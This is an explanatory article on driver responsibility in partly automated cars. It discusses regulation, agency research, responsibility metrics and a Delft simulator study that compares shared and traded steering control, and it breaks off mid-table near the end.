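# Driver responsibility in partly automated cars: designing against steering conflict and passivity

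## What a partly automated car asks of its driver

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for long periods while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Engineers also call it Level 2, after the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that regulators refer to. The scale runs from Level 0, where the car offers only warnings and momentary help, to Level 5, where it can drive itself under all conditions. Christoph Stiller, who researches self-driving cars at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) that practically every carmaker in the world now offers a Level 2 system.

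The driver of a partly automated car is responsible for how it drives, as in an ordinary car, even though the system does most of the steering and braking. How designers set up the steering wheel, the warnings and the handovers may affect whether drivers continue to treat the car's behaviour as their responsibility.

### A motorway drive at Level 2

A driver joins a motorway in a new BMW iX3 with a route set in the navigation. According to BMW Group's *BMW Highway Assistant*, the system can assist from the motorway entrance to the exit, and on suitable stretches the driver may take both hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. The car holds its speed, keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front and stays in the middle of the lane. When the system suggests a lane change, BMW Group says, the driver confirms it with a glance in the wing mirror and the car completes it. A camera tracks the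 driver's line of sight, eyes and head movements. Near the exit, the car prompts the driver to put their hands back on the wheel.

The driver's remaining work is less visible. In its chart of the levels, SAE (2021) tells drivers at Level 2 that they must "constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. That includes times when the system gives no warning. If the car's sensors miss a motorcyclist at the edge of the lane, for example, no alarm sounds. Engineers call this a silent failure, and at Level 2 the driver must notice it.

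*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule for approving such systems, divides driving into operational functions, which are basic control actions such as steering and braking, and tactical functions, which involve planning manoeuvres, such as deciding to overtake. On the BMW drive, the system does nearly all the operational work and some of the tactical work, since it proposes the lane change. Under the regulation, however, the system only assists, and the driver alone is in charge of both.

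The driver is therefore responsible by default if the car hits the motorcyclist. BMW Group states that the driver always remains responsible, and Mercedes-Benz tells buyers of its S-Class in a footnote that its assistance systems "do not relieve you of your responsibility as the driver". UNECE takes the same position even for manoeuvres that the system itself starts. However, its regulation governs vehicle approval and sets no duties for drivers, so it presupposes the driver's responsibility rather than creating it. UNECE also concedes that a system may not obey every traffic rule in every country, and relies on the driver to stay involved and make up for this.

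Partly automated cars require less and less visible action from their drivers. On a test drive near Sindelfingen in November 2026, a dpa reporter watched a Mercedes GLC overtake repeatedly while the driver's hands lay in his lap, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung reported. Mercedes plans to introduce hands-free motorway driving with automatically initiated lane changes in Germany and the United States, starting at the end of 2026. In January, delegates at UNECE had endorsed rules that permit overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers using such a system no longer need to confirm the manoeuvre with a glance, but they have the same duty to supervise the car as before.

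### How Level 3 differs

A Level 3 drive can look the same from outside the car, but the rules for the driver's attention differ. The system drives by itself under limited conditions, and the driver may stop watching the traffic until the system signals them to take over.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, described how this worked in a Mercedes with the Drive Pilot system. The driver could activate it only when the car was in the right-hand lane, another vehicle was ahead, and the outside temperature was above 4 degrees Celsius. After pressing a button, the driver could watch a film or work on a laptop. If the system detected a problem such as roadworks or missing lane markings, an alarm sounded and the driver had to take the wheel. If the driver did not react, the car carried out an emergency manoeuvre.

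Noticing trouble is the system's job at Level 3 and the driver's job at Level 2. A Level 3 system has to handle every situation that engineers can reasonably expect within its operating conditions, and recognise when those conditions are ending. A Level 2 system may warn the driver at its limits, but the driver cannot count on a warning. A driver may therefore read a laptop at Level 3 but not at Level 2, where the driver's one continuous duty is to watch for trouble.

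Level 3 has so far remained a niche product. Mercedes no longer offers it in the revised S-Class, and BMW dropped it from the 7 Series, probably because too few customers wanted a system that worked only at lower speeds. For now, most people who buy a car that steers itself must supervise it.

### Three senses of responsibility

"The driver is responsible" can mean several things. Assigned responsibility is what the driver is answerable for according to the law, the manual or the public. It includes legal liability, the duties of a driver, and blame from other people after a crash. Felt responsibility is how far the driver feels answerable for the car's behaviour. Causal responsibility is about who actually caused the outcome.

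In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) treated blame and causal responsibility as separate judgements when they studied crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving. People also do not assign responsibility solely according to who has physical control. The literature review in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) includes research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

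A short crash story shows how much the senses of responsibility can differ. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) wrote it for a survey in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. In the story, a partly automated car has driven without trouble for a long time. The driver is not using a phone or screen, but their mind has wandered to their holiday plans. The car then meets a situation it cannot handle and requests an immediate takeover. The driver fails to take control in time, and the car crashes.

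Assigned responsibility is fairly clear here, at least on paper. Manufacturers' terms of use require the driver to stay vigilant and ready to take over at any time, and this driver did not. Causal responsibility is more mixed, because the automation failed in a situation that demanded an instant response and the driver did not give one. We don't know from the story how responsible the driver felt. They may have thought of themselves as in charge all along, or they may have slipped into thinking like a passenger and seen a crash as something that happens to them.

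The case also shows that all three senses leave out one condition, the driver's ability. Beckers and colleagues define ability as having the competence, skill and opportunity to take control, and opportunity includes time. A driver with a working steering wheel within reach may still not have time to understand what is happening. Beckers and colleagues argue that drivers should bear less responsibility when using automation has itself weakened their ability, and they cite legal scholars who want manufacturers to bear part of the liability. Opponents can reply that the driver chose to use the system and knew its terms.

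Drivers can also feel responsible for events they could not influence. A conscientious driver may feel guilty about a swerve that the automation made too quickly for anyone to stop. A design that encouraged such feelings would only make drivers easier to blame. A stronger feeling of responsibility is therefore worth having only if it leads drivers to watch the road and step in, and if the car leaves them able to do so.

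### Ways of dividing the steering

Much of the research on this subject compares ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. The basic distinction comes from the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, whose 1978 definitions *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

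**Control authority** is how strongly one party's input determines what the car does. A driver has full authority over the steering when the car goes exactly where they steer, and none when turning the wheel has no effect. Authority can take any value between these extremes and can change during a drive.

**Traded control** means that either the driver or the automation steers, and control passes between them. The trigger can be a button, a push on the wheel or a decision by the software, as when emergency braking overrides the driver. While the automation has control, the driver must monitor it.

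In **haptic shared control**, the driver and the automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time and communicate through it. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* describes a loop in which the driver feels a feedback torque (a turning force) through the wheel and the automation measures the resulting steering angle.

Steering conflict occurs when the driver and the automation try to turn the wheel in opposite directions at once. Suppose the driver applies a torque of 3 newton metres to the left while the automation applies 2 to the right. Ignoring the forces from the tyres, the wheel moves left under a net torque of 1 newton metre, and the driver feels the automation's torque as resistance. If the automation applies 4 newton metres instead, it has enough authority to override the driver, and the wheel moves right, against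 the driver's hands.

In production cars, **cooperative steering** is lane centering that stays on while the driver steers within the lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tests for it by having a driver move the car gently from one side of the lane to the other. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Ford's and Nissan's systems kept working during this manoeuvre, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped centering the car.

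After such an interruption, the Tesla driver had to switch the system back on. The General Motors system could resume by itself, sometimes after a delay, but only once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering. Like Ford's and Nissan's systems, BMW's newest does not immediately switch off when the driver steers. The label covers only whether the support continues, so two cars that pass the test can still differ a good deal in how hard the wheel pushes back.

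**Attention reminders** are alerts a car issues when the driver's hands appear to be off the wheel or their eyes off the road. According to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*, when UNECE first adopted its regulation, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and the car had to monitor whether they were looking at the road, with alarms after five seconds. If the driver ignores the warnings, the system has to stop the car.

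Reminders are limited because current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task, as UNECE acknowledges in the regulation. The daydreaming driver in the crash story could have faced the road the whole time without triggering an alert.

### The design problem

A designer can make the automation too forceful or leave the driver too little to do. If the automation pushes hard against the driver's hands, the driver may feel forced into a manoeuvre and conclude that it was the car's doing. A driver left idle while the automation handles everything may withdraw from steering, watching and deciding, which researchers call passivity, and may stop caring how the car behaves. Better technology may not solve this second problem, since UNECE warns in its regulation that drivers tend to trust a system more and supervise it less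 the better it works.

The obvious fix for either passivity or steering conflict can cause the other. If the driver steers along with the automation, they have something to do, but the two may steer toward different paths. Automation that gives way at the driver's first touch avoids most of this conflict, but the driver goes back to watching between touches.

Choosing a task for the driver is harder on uneventful roads. In dense traffic, drivers can naturally take part by judging gaps, passing lorries and letting merging cars in. A straight, empty motorway offers few such opportunities, so any task a designer adds there has to come from the car rather than the road, and drivers may well regard it as a nuisance.

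Some researchers approach the problem through meaningful human control, which requires that an automated system respond to the reasons of the relevant humans and that its actions be traceable to a responsible human. The advice to avoid both extremes comes from George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), who ran a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They named low-demand driving, which is uneventful and requires little of the driver, as a key area for further research.

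## Theory: why force and idleness may both weaken felt responsibility

The Delft advice assumes that drivers feel answerable for a car's behaviour partly because they feel that they are driving it. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. A driver who swerves around a pothole has this feeling without thinking about it. It differs from felt responsibility, since a driver who feels no control over the car may still accept that watching the road is their job. Most of the relevant theories concern agency, attention or control, so applying them to felt responsibility takes a further inference.

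### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a numbered scale. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes the judgement of agency, an explicit conclusion about who did something, from the feeling of agency, which comes before any reflection. Ratings capture the judgement of agency. They can be biased because people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to score them differently even when their experience is the same (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*).

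Intentional binding is an indirect measure based on how people perceive time. In the original procedure, a participant watches a fast clock hand, presses a key whenever they like and hears a tone a quarter of a second later. They then report where the hand stood at the press or at the tone. People who press voluntarily tend to place the press too late and the tone too early, so the gap between action and effect seems shorter than it was. After an involuntary movement, the gap seems longer.

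Many experimenters now ask participants to estimate the gap before the tone. If the tone came after 500 milliseconds and the participant estimates 400, the binding is 100 milliseconds. Researchers interpret greater binding as a stronger sense of agency.

Critics dispute that reading. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found about as much binding without an intended action as with one. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research that attributes the effect to causation rather than intention. If these critics are right, a shortened gap shows only that someone took one event to have caused another.

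Binding is also awkward to use in a car because it requires a delay between action and effect, and a car that responded to the steering wheel a quarter of a second late would be hard to drive. Researchers who study drivers therefore have to rely mostly on ratings.

### Matching intentions and rising automation

According to the comparator model, long the dominant account of agency, the brain predicts the sensory result of each movement and compares it with the actual result. The sense of agency arises when the two match and weakens when they don't. In a partly automated car the match is rarely exact, because the automation also moves the car. Wen and colleagues suggest that a coarser comparison, whether the car goes where the driver intends, matters more there.

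Several experiments in their review support this. In one, participants steered a dot on a screen with delayed controls, which made the game very hard. Their sense of agency rose when a computer ignored their wrong commands, even though the dot followed fewer of their commands. In another, two people acted together, one deciding and the other following. Followers reported high agency when they shared the decider's intention and low agency when their intentions conflicted, while deciders reported high agency in both cases. A driver whose steering is overridden by the car is in a similar position to a follower whose intention conflicts with the decider's.

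*Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020) directly tested how force on the hand affects the sense of agency. The 22 participants moved a handle towards one of three targets while a motor pushed it towards the correct target, pushed it towards a wrong one, or did nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their agency at 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a helpful push and 0.56 with a wrong one. Only the difference between no push and the wrong push was statistically reliable. The study found no overall effect of the push on binding.

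Participants tended to feel less in control when the motor pushed the wrong way than when it pushed helpfully, even though they supplied slightly more of the useful force (80 per cent, against 77 per cent with the helpful push).

Automation tends to lower agency when it takes over the deciding as well as the doing. In a flight simulator experiment by Bruno Berberian and colleagues, participants had to turn an aircraft away from a conflict while the autopilot took over more or fewer of the steps: choosing a heading, entering it and carrying it out. Their estimates of the gap between pressing the final button and seeing the result grew longer as automation rose, which suggests weaker agency. Their ratings fell too, as Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) report in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*

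Pagliari and colleagues also describe an experiment that varied how many actions participants could choose from. Agency was strongest with the most options and weakest with only one. This is relevant to the idle driver, whose only remaining choices are to leave the car alone or interrupt it.

The dot game shows that automation does not always have this effect. But its players did badly without help, and the computer let them succeed more often. Few drivers need help to stay in their lane on a straight road, so lane centering there may do much less for their sense of agency.

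### How far an order resembles a push

Some of the best-known evidence that pressure weakens agency comes from orders rather than physical force. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) tested women in pairs. One woman could earn five pence by pressing a key that took money from her partner or, in another group, gave her partner a painful electric shock. She chose freely in some trials, while in others an experimenter stood beside her and gave her orders. After each press she heard a tone and estimated the delay between the two.

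The average estimate was 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 after orders, which suggests that people felt less agency under orders. The effect did not depend on whether the press did any harm. In a second experiment, 20 women also rated their responsibility, at 87 per cent when they chose freely and 35 per cent when they obeyed.

A weakness of the first experiment is that the free choices always came before the orders. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the task with 25 participants in a brain scanner. Orders again cut their responsibility ratings sharply, but binding did not change. Among 25 participants outside the scanner, binding fell by only 16 milliseconds.

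The researchers suggest that orders felt weaker in the scanner because the experimenter was in another room. *Only giving orders?*, a follow-up by Caspar's group, again found weaker binding in people who received orders. The drop in rated responsibility is large in both the 2016 and 2021 studies, but the effect on binding is less dependable.

The 2016 experiments included a control condition closer to a push from a steering wheel, in which the experimenter pressed the participant's finger down on the key. Participants rated their responsibility for these presses at 18 per cent, about half the figure for presses made under orders. The comparison is rough, since these presses involved no money or shock, but it suggests that moving someone's hand can reduce felt responsibility at least as much as telling them to move it.

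People who follow orders have an obvious person to blame, whereas a driver in conflict with the car has to blame a machine or its distant maker. The driver can also push back, which the participant whose finger the experimenter pressed could hardly do. A driver who overpowers the wheel to avoid a motorcyclist has decided and acted, and may well feel more responsible than before. The coercion findings therefore apply best to conflicts in which the car overpowers the driver or the driver gives up.

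People may also respond differently to machines than to other people. In *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, participants triggered a tone by pressing a touchpad, but believed that a partner might have triggered it instead. When the partner was a computer, they showed no binding, even when they were convinced that they had caused the tone. If that result carries over to cars, sharing a task with a machine could weaken agency even without force.

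### Why idle drivers withdraw

Passivity needs a different explanation, because the car isn't exerting any force on the driver. Research on it goes back to studies of radar operators in the 1940s. People who watch for rare signals get worse at detecting them over time, which researchers now call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* reports that most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes and that it is especially likely in undemanding tasks with rare signals. Supervising a reliable car on a quiet motorway is such a task.

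Underload theories attribute the decline to boredom. As the task becomes monotonous, people perform it mindlessly or turn their attention to their own thoughts. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence that people did worse on less demanding tasks than when they had two tasks at once, and reported more off-task thoughts over time.

The main objection to underload theories is that people find vigilance tasks tiring and stressful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that early versions, which attributed poor vigilance to low arousal, could not explain this. Later accounts based on mind-wandering can. Rival overload theories hold that sustained watching drains a limited pool of mental resources. The dispute matters for design because an extra task might help a bored driver but would further burden one whose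 resources were running out.

Passive fatigue is the tiredness that builds up when someone monitors a system for a long time and rarely has to act. Active fatigue comes from sustained effort, such as hours of steering through heavy traffic. Passive fatigue is hard to isolate as a cause. People whose vigilance has declined are prone to both distraction and drowsiness, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. A researcher cannot tell from a slow reaction alone whether the driver was passively fatigued, bored or short of sleep.

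Human factors researchers Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. On this theory, a driver with little to do uses less attention and also has less available. If a lorry ahead then brakes hard, demand rises faster than capacity can recover, and the driver copes worse than someone who had been steering all along.

The theory is difficult to test because nobody can observe attentional capacity directly. A driver who reacts late may have less attention to give, or may have plenty but be thinking about something other than driving. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* cites many studies in which drivers were slow to respond when the car prompted them to resume control, but either explanation could account for the delay.

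These theories concern attention, and a driver can lose track of the traffic while still feeling fully responsible for it. The sense of agency may link attention to felt responsibility. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that people monitor events more closely when they control them, so a driver with little sense of agency may also watch less closely. Pagliari and colleagues raise the possibility that a loss of agency is a form of moral disengagement.

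### How much does the driver contribute?

A driver's causal responsibility can shrink whatever the driver feels. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure it with information theory. Imagine an observer who knows everything the automation senses, concludes and selects. If the observer can predict exactly what the car will do, the driver is adding nothing. Any remaining uncertainty must come from the driver. The model expresses this as a ratio:

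Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- Resp(Z) is the human's share of causal responsibility, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
- Z is the action that the whole system carries out, such as staying in lane or moving over.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's readings of m features of its surroundings, such as the distance to the next car.
- Yₐ is the automation's analysis of those readings, in the form of a probability for each possible situation.
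- Yₛ is the action that the automation selects.
- H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of action z and the sum runs over all possible actions.
- The vertical bar means "given". With a single automation variable Y, H(Z | Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(z | y) log₂ p(z | y). Here p(y) is the probability that Y takes the value y, and p(z | y) is the probability of action z when it does.

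Douer and Meyer's example is an automated weapon, so the road figures below are illustrative. Suppose the car proposes either staying in lane or moving over, and let Y stand for all the automation's information and selections. On a busy road, the car proposes each action half the time, and the driver does the opposite in one case in ten. On a nearly empty road, it proposes moving over in one case in a hundred, and the driver does the opposite in one case in a thousand.

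| | Busy road | Nearly empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Automation proposes moving over | 50% | 1% |
| Driver does the opposite | 10% | 0.1% |
| Car actually moves over | 50% | 1.098% |
| H(Z), total uncertainty | 1.000 bit | 0.087 bits |
| H(Z given Y), uncertainty due to the driver | 0.469 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Resp(Z) | 0.47 | 0.13 |

For the busy road, the numerator is −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.469, and dividing by 1 bit gives 0.47. The driver overrules a tenth of the proposals but scores nearly a half because the formula measures unpredictability rather than counting decisions. The same steps give 0.13 for the nearly empty road.

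The measure is least informative about the low-demand driving that most concerns the Delft researchers, such as driving on an empty road. If the car always stays in lane and the driver never intervenes, H(Z) is zero and the ratio is undefined. If the automation always proposes staying in lane and the driver moves over once in a thousand cases, for reasons that cannot be predicted from the sensor data, all the uncertainty comes from the driver and the score jumps to 1.

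It also averages over many events, assumes that driver and automation behave consistently over time, and leaves out how long the driver has to react. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an earlier model for single events, which scores responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. If a driver could have saved the motorcyclist by steering away, N is 0 and the score is 1. The same driver might therefore score 0.13 across a year of quiet motorway driving and 1 for the crash.

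### Meaningful human control

The theory of meaningful human control describes what a system should be like for a human to be responsible for it. George and colleagues call its two conditions tracking (the system responds to human reasons) and tracing (its actions can be traced back to a responsible human). A car would meet the tracking condition if it left a cyclist extra room because its driver and the traffic authorities want cyclists to be safe. Under tracing, the responsible human may be an engineer or a regulator as well as the driver.

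These conditions are abstract, so Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that designers can work towards:

- The system has a clearly defined moral operating domain, and mechanisms keep it there. The domain covers the circumstances in which using the system is morally acceptable, as well as those it can technically handle.
- Human and automation have compatible representations of each other, their surroundings and that domain. A driver who thinks the car has seen a motorcyclist, when it has not, lacks this.
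- The human has sufficient ability and authority to control the outcome. A wheel that yields to the driver gives authority, but a driver who has lost track of the traffic may lack the ability to use it.
- People can link the automation's actions to a human who is aware of being responsible for them.

The Delft researchers based their rating questions on the last three. Steering conflict can weaken shared representations and authority, while passivity can weaken the driver's ability and awareness.

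The theory gives no threshold for when ability and authority are "sufficient". Asking drivers does not settle the question, because they may feel in control when they have little real influence, as George and colleagues acknowledge. Douer and Meyer are more critical, arguing that broad demands for meaningful human control can mislead policymakers, because a person with an official role in the system may still barely affect what it does.

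### Should a driver who does almost nothing feel responsible?

Research on agency and the theory of meaningful human control both suggest that drivers will feel less responsible when the car forces them into a manoeuvre they did not intend. Idleness seems harmful on nearly every account, because fewer choices weaken agency, low demand lets attention drift, and the driver's causal contribution usually falls. The best system seems to be one that acts in line with the driver's intentions and still regularly requires the driver's input.

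Those two aims can conflict. Assistance that matches a driver's intentions may preserve the feeling of control but leave the driver less to do, and underload theories predict that the driver's mind will then wander. Pagliari and colleagues note that an illusion of control might keep operators engaged, but that creating one raises ethical questions. A driver with this illusion would feel responsible for actions that the car mostly performed.

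In Douer and Meyer's model, operators have more causal responsibility when their preferences differ from the automation's. In one version of the weapons example, the automation was three times as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. The operator's responsibility was below 10 per cent when the two had similar preferences, but between 40 and 50 per cent when their preferences differed widely, because the operator relied less on the automation. A car that drives in a style its owner dislikes could likewise increase the owner's causal responsibility while making them feel less in control.

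The theories differ most over the driver who contributes almost nothing. Douer and Meyer warn that holding such people responsible may expose them to unjustified liability and needless self-blame. Yet responsibility cannot depend only on how much a person contributes. A lifeguard who rescues no one all summer is still responsible for watching the swimmers. A driver on an empty motorway has a similar duty to watch, and it makes sense for them to feel responsible for doing so even when the car needs no help.

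Feeling responsible for a crash, however, should depend on whether the driver had a real chance to prevent it. Pools rotate their lifeguards because nobody can watch well for hours, but a driver alone in a car has no one to relieve them. If a design predictably wears down the driver's attention, the tracing condition allows for the shared liability that some legal scholars want.

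## The Delft simulator experiment behind the advice

George and colleagues wanted to know whether a driver's feelings of control and responsibility correlate with anything a car can record, such as how hard the driver pushes on the wheel or how late they react. They compared haptic shared control with traded control while the automation repeatedly steered towards a motorcyclist. Most earlier studies of perceived responsibility had used traded control, according to *Impact of control authority on the drivers' perceived responsibility*, another Delft study. George and colleagues' advice to avoid force and passivity comes near the end of their paper and rests less on the recordings than on what a few participants wrote afterwards.

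### Steering towards a motorcyclist

The 24 participants were 23 to 36 years old, and most were students or worked in academia. Each sat in a fixed-base (non-moving) simulator, wearing a virtual reality headset and holding a steering wheel with a motor that could push back. The simulator kept the car at 50 km/h, and participants could only steer.

Participants drove along a two-lane rural road behind nine vehicles travelling at 40 km/h, while five others came the other way. To pass, they had to pull out into the oncoming lane repeatedly. At a speed difference of 10 km/h, gaining 30 metres on another vehicle takes about 11 seconds, so each pass kept them in the oncoming lane for some time.

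The automation followed a pre-recorded path by steering towards a point slightly ahead on it. In every automated trial, that path crossed the path of a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect them. The car left the overtaking lane too early, while the motorcyclist was still beside it, according to *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a dissertation by one of the study's two lead authors. No alarm sounded, and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the participant intervened. A second motorcyclist was in no danger. The researchers varied the endangered motorcyclist's place in the traffic so that participants could not learn where to expect the failure.

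After four practice drives, each participant completed one manual trial and eight automated ones, four in each control mode, in random order. The 192 automated trials each lasted about 103 seconds and covered about 1.4 kilometres. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely, and that they remained fully responsible. Participants therefore expected problems, which occurred in every automated trial.

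### How the two controllers worked

Under shared control, the automation continuously applied force to the steering wheel, so a driver who wanted to stay out until the motorcyclist was clear had to steer against that force.

Under traded control, the automation's authority fell to zero when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and the driver then steered alone. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, that takes a force of 1 newton at the rim, about the weight of a small apple. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than one second, the automation's torque gradually increased until it had full authority or the driver intervened again.

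Suppose a driver feels the wheel turning towards the motorcyclist, pushes against it for two seconds and relaxes. The automation stops steering when the push starts, and begins steering back to its recorded path one second after the driver relaxes. If the motorcyclist is still alongside, the driver has to push again. Four participants wrote that readjusting after abrupt takeovers made them feel less in control.

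Neither controller adapted to the driver or issued warnings. Both followed the Four Design Choices Architecture, a template for tuning steering support. One of its settings determines how strongly the wheel helps with upcoming curves. In *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, drivers' acceptance rose as that setting increased up to 1. Suryana notes that the strength of haptic guidance can vary continuously and that the Delft experiment tested only two strengths. The results may not apply to controllers that adjust their support to the driver's behaviour, such as the one in *Adaptive Haptic Shared Control for Vehicle Steering*.

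### Measuring steering conflict

George and colleagues measured steering conflict by multiplying the two torques and reversing the sign:

C(t) = −τ_H(t) × τ_A(t)

- C(t) is the conflict at time t, in newton metres squared.
- τ_H(t) is the torque that the human driver applies.
- τ_A(t) is the torque that the automation applies.

Torques to the left and right have opposite signs, so C is positive when the two parties oppose each other. Torques of 0.2 newton metres or less do not count, which removes small fluctuations. In the examples below, left is positive.

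| Driver's torque (Nm) | Automation's torque (Nm) | C | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 left | 2 right | 6 | Conflict, driver stronger |
| 6 left | 1 right | 6 | Conflict, driver much stronger |
| 1 left | 6 right | 6 | Conflict, automation much stronger |
| 3 left | 2 left | −6 | No conflict |
| 0.1 left | 3 right | 0 | Driver's torque below the threshold |

The three conflicts have the same score, although the automation overpowers the driver in one of them. That difference probably affects how responsible the driver feels, since only a driver who wins the struggle has carried out their own decision.

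The researchers then averaged conflict over each trial, so the score doesn't show when it happened. If the driver applies 3 newton metres against the automation's 2 for two seconds and there is no other conflict, the average over 103 seconds is (3 × 2 × 2) ÷ 103, or about 0.12. A driver who applies 0.4 against 0.3 for the whole trial also scores 0.12, despite feeling slight, constant resistance rather than a short, strong conflict near a motorcyclist. George and colleagues recommend that future studies analyse individual events.

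### Faster reactions and lower peak torque under shared control

The researchers compared the two modes with statistical models that accounted for each participant's baseline. They expressed each measure in standard deviations, so a slope of 1.33 for reaction time means reactions were 1.33 standard deviations slower under traded control.

| Measure | Traded compared with shared control | p-value |
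|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Highest steering torque by the driver | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Average conflict | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Distance from the automation's path | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Jerk (abruptness of the car's motion) | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Under shared control, participants reacted sooner, pushed less hard at their peak and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist. The last of these was measured by time to collision, which is how long two road users have before they would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The evidence for this improvement is weaker than for the others, because it was not significant when Suryana analysed the same eight comparisons with a stricter threshold of 0.006 to allow for the number of tests.

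The difference in reaction time is large, but some of it may come from how the researchers measured it. In both modes, timing started when the automation's torque began to change quickly. It stopped when conflict first appeared under shared control, or when the automation's authority fell below a set level under traded control. A driver who was already holding the wheel firmly could conflict with the shared controller almost at once, without noticing the danger.

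Takeovers are even harder to compare. Under shared control, the researchers counted one each time conflict rose from zero, while under traded control they counted one each time the driver's push switched the automation off. If a driver resisted the wheel in three quick bursts, the shared-control count could rise by three, but the traded-control count would rise by only one because the automation would still be off after the first burst. George and colleagues take the higher number under shared control as a sign of greater readiness to act, but it may partly reflect the difference in counting.

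Peak torque is the safer comparison because it had the same definition in both modes. However, it doesn't measure only the conflict between driver and automation, because it includes steering after the traded controller had disengaged. A driver who reacted late and swerved hard would record a high peak even with no opposing torque from the automation.

### Feeling understood and feeling in control

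After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. They tended to rate shared control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. The researchers had made no predictions about these differences and treat them as exploratory.

The researchers predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and the data confirmed one. The more conflict in a trial, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions, with a slope of −0.34 (p = 0.001). When Suryana analysed the modes separately, the slope was −0.44 under traded control and only −0.04 under shared control. The link therefore seems to come mainly from traded control, where the controller gave way at a light push.

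Both controllers followed a fixed path with fixed settings, so neither adapted to the driver. George and colleagues suggest that careful tuning can make drivers feel understood even without such adaptation. That could make driving more pleasant, but drivers who feel understood may also wrongly assume that the car has detected hazards such as the motorcyclist.

Another predicted link was significant, but in the opposite direction. Participants who reacted later in a trial tended to report more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.01). Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and reacted late. George and colleagues doubt this explanation because participants both reacted faster and reported more control under shared control. However, their model already accounts for the control mode, so complacency could still operate within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger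 correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. On either explanation, a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to how well they are controlling the car.

### Responsibility ratings

The researchers measured felt responsibility by asking participants to rate the statement "I felt responsible for the driving task". Ratings were relatively high in both modes and did not differ significantly. Suryana reports a gap of 0.28 in favour of shared control (p = 0.21), compared with a gap of 1.03 for sufficient control.

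This does not show that the two modes have the same effect on responsibility. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the high ratings left little room for an increase. The model also adjusts for reaction time, takeovers and other behaviour that the control mode changes. If shared control makes drivers feel more responsible by getting them to act more often, this adjustment could remove part of the effect.

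The wording is also a problem, because a single question cannot separate two senses of responsibility. A participant might accept that the driving task was their job, as the researchers had told them, without feeling answerable for a swerve that the automation began.

George and colleagues conclude that telling drivers about their responsibility beforehand was enough for them to internalise it. But the experiment had no comparison group of unbriefed drivers, so it cannot show that the briefing caused this. Participants may have felt responsible because they knew the system was unreliable, because they had to overtake towards oncoming traffic, or because they were holding a steering wheel.

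The researchers predicted that drivers would feel more responsible when they took over more often and when the car strayed further from the automation's path. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other links in each mode separately, and three involving responsibility had p-values below 0.05.

| Slope with the responsibility rating | Shared control | Traded control |
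|---|---|---|
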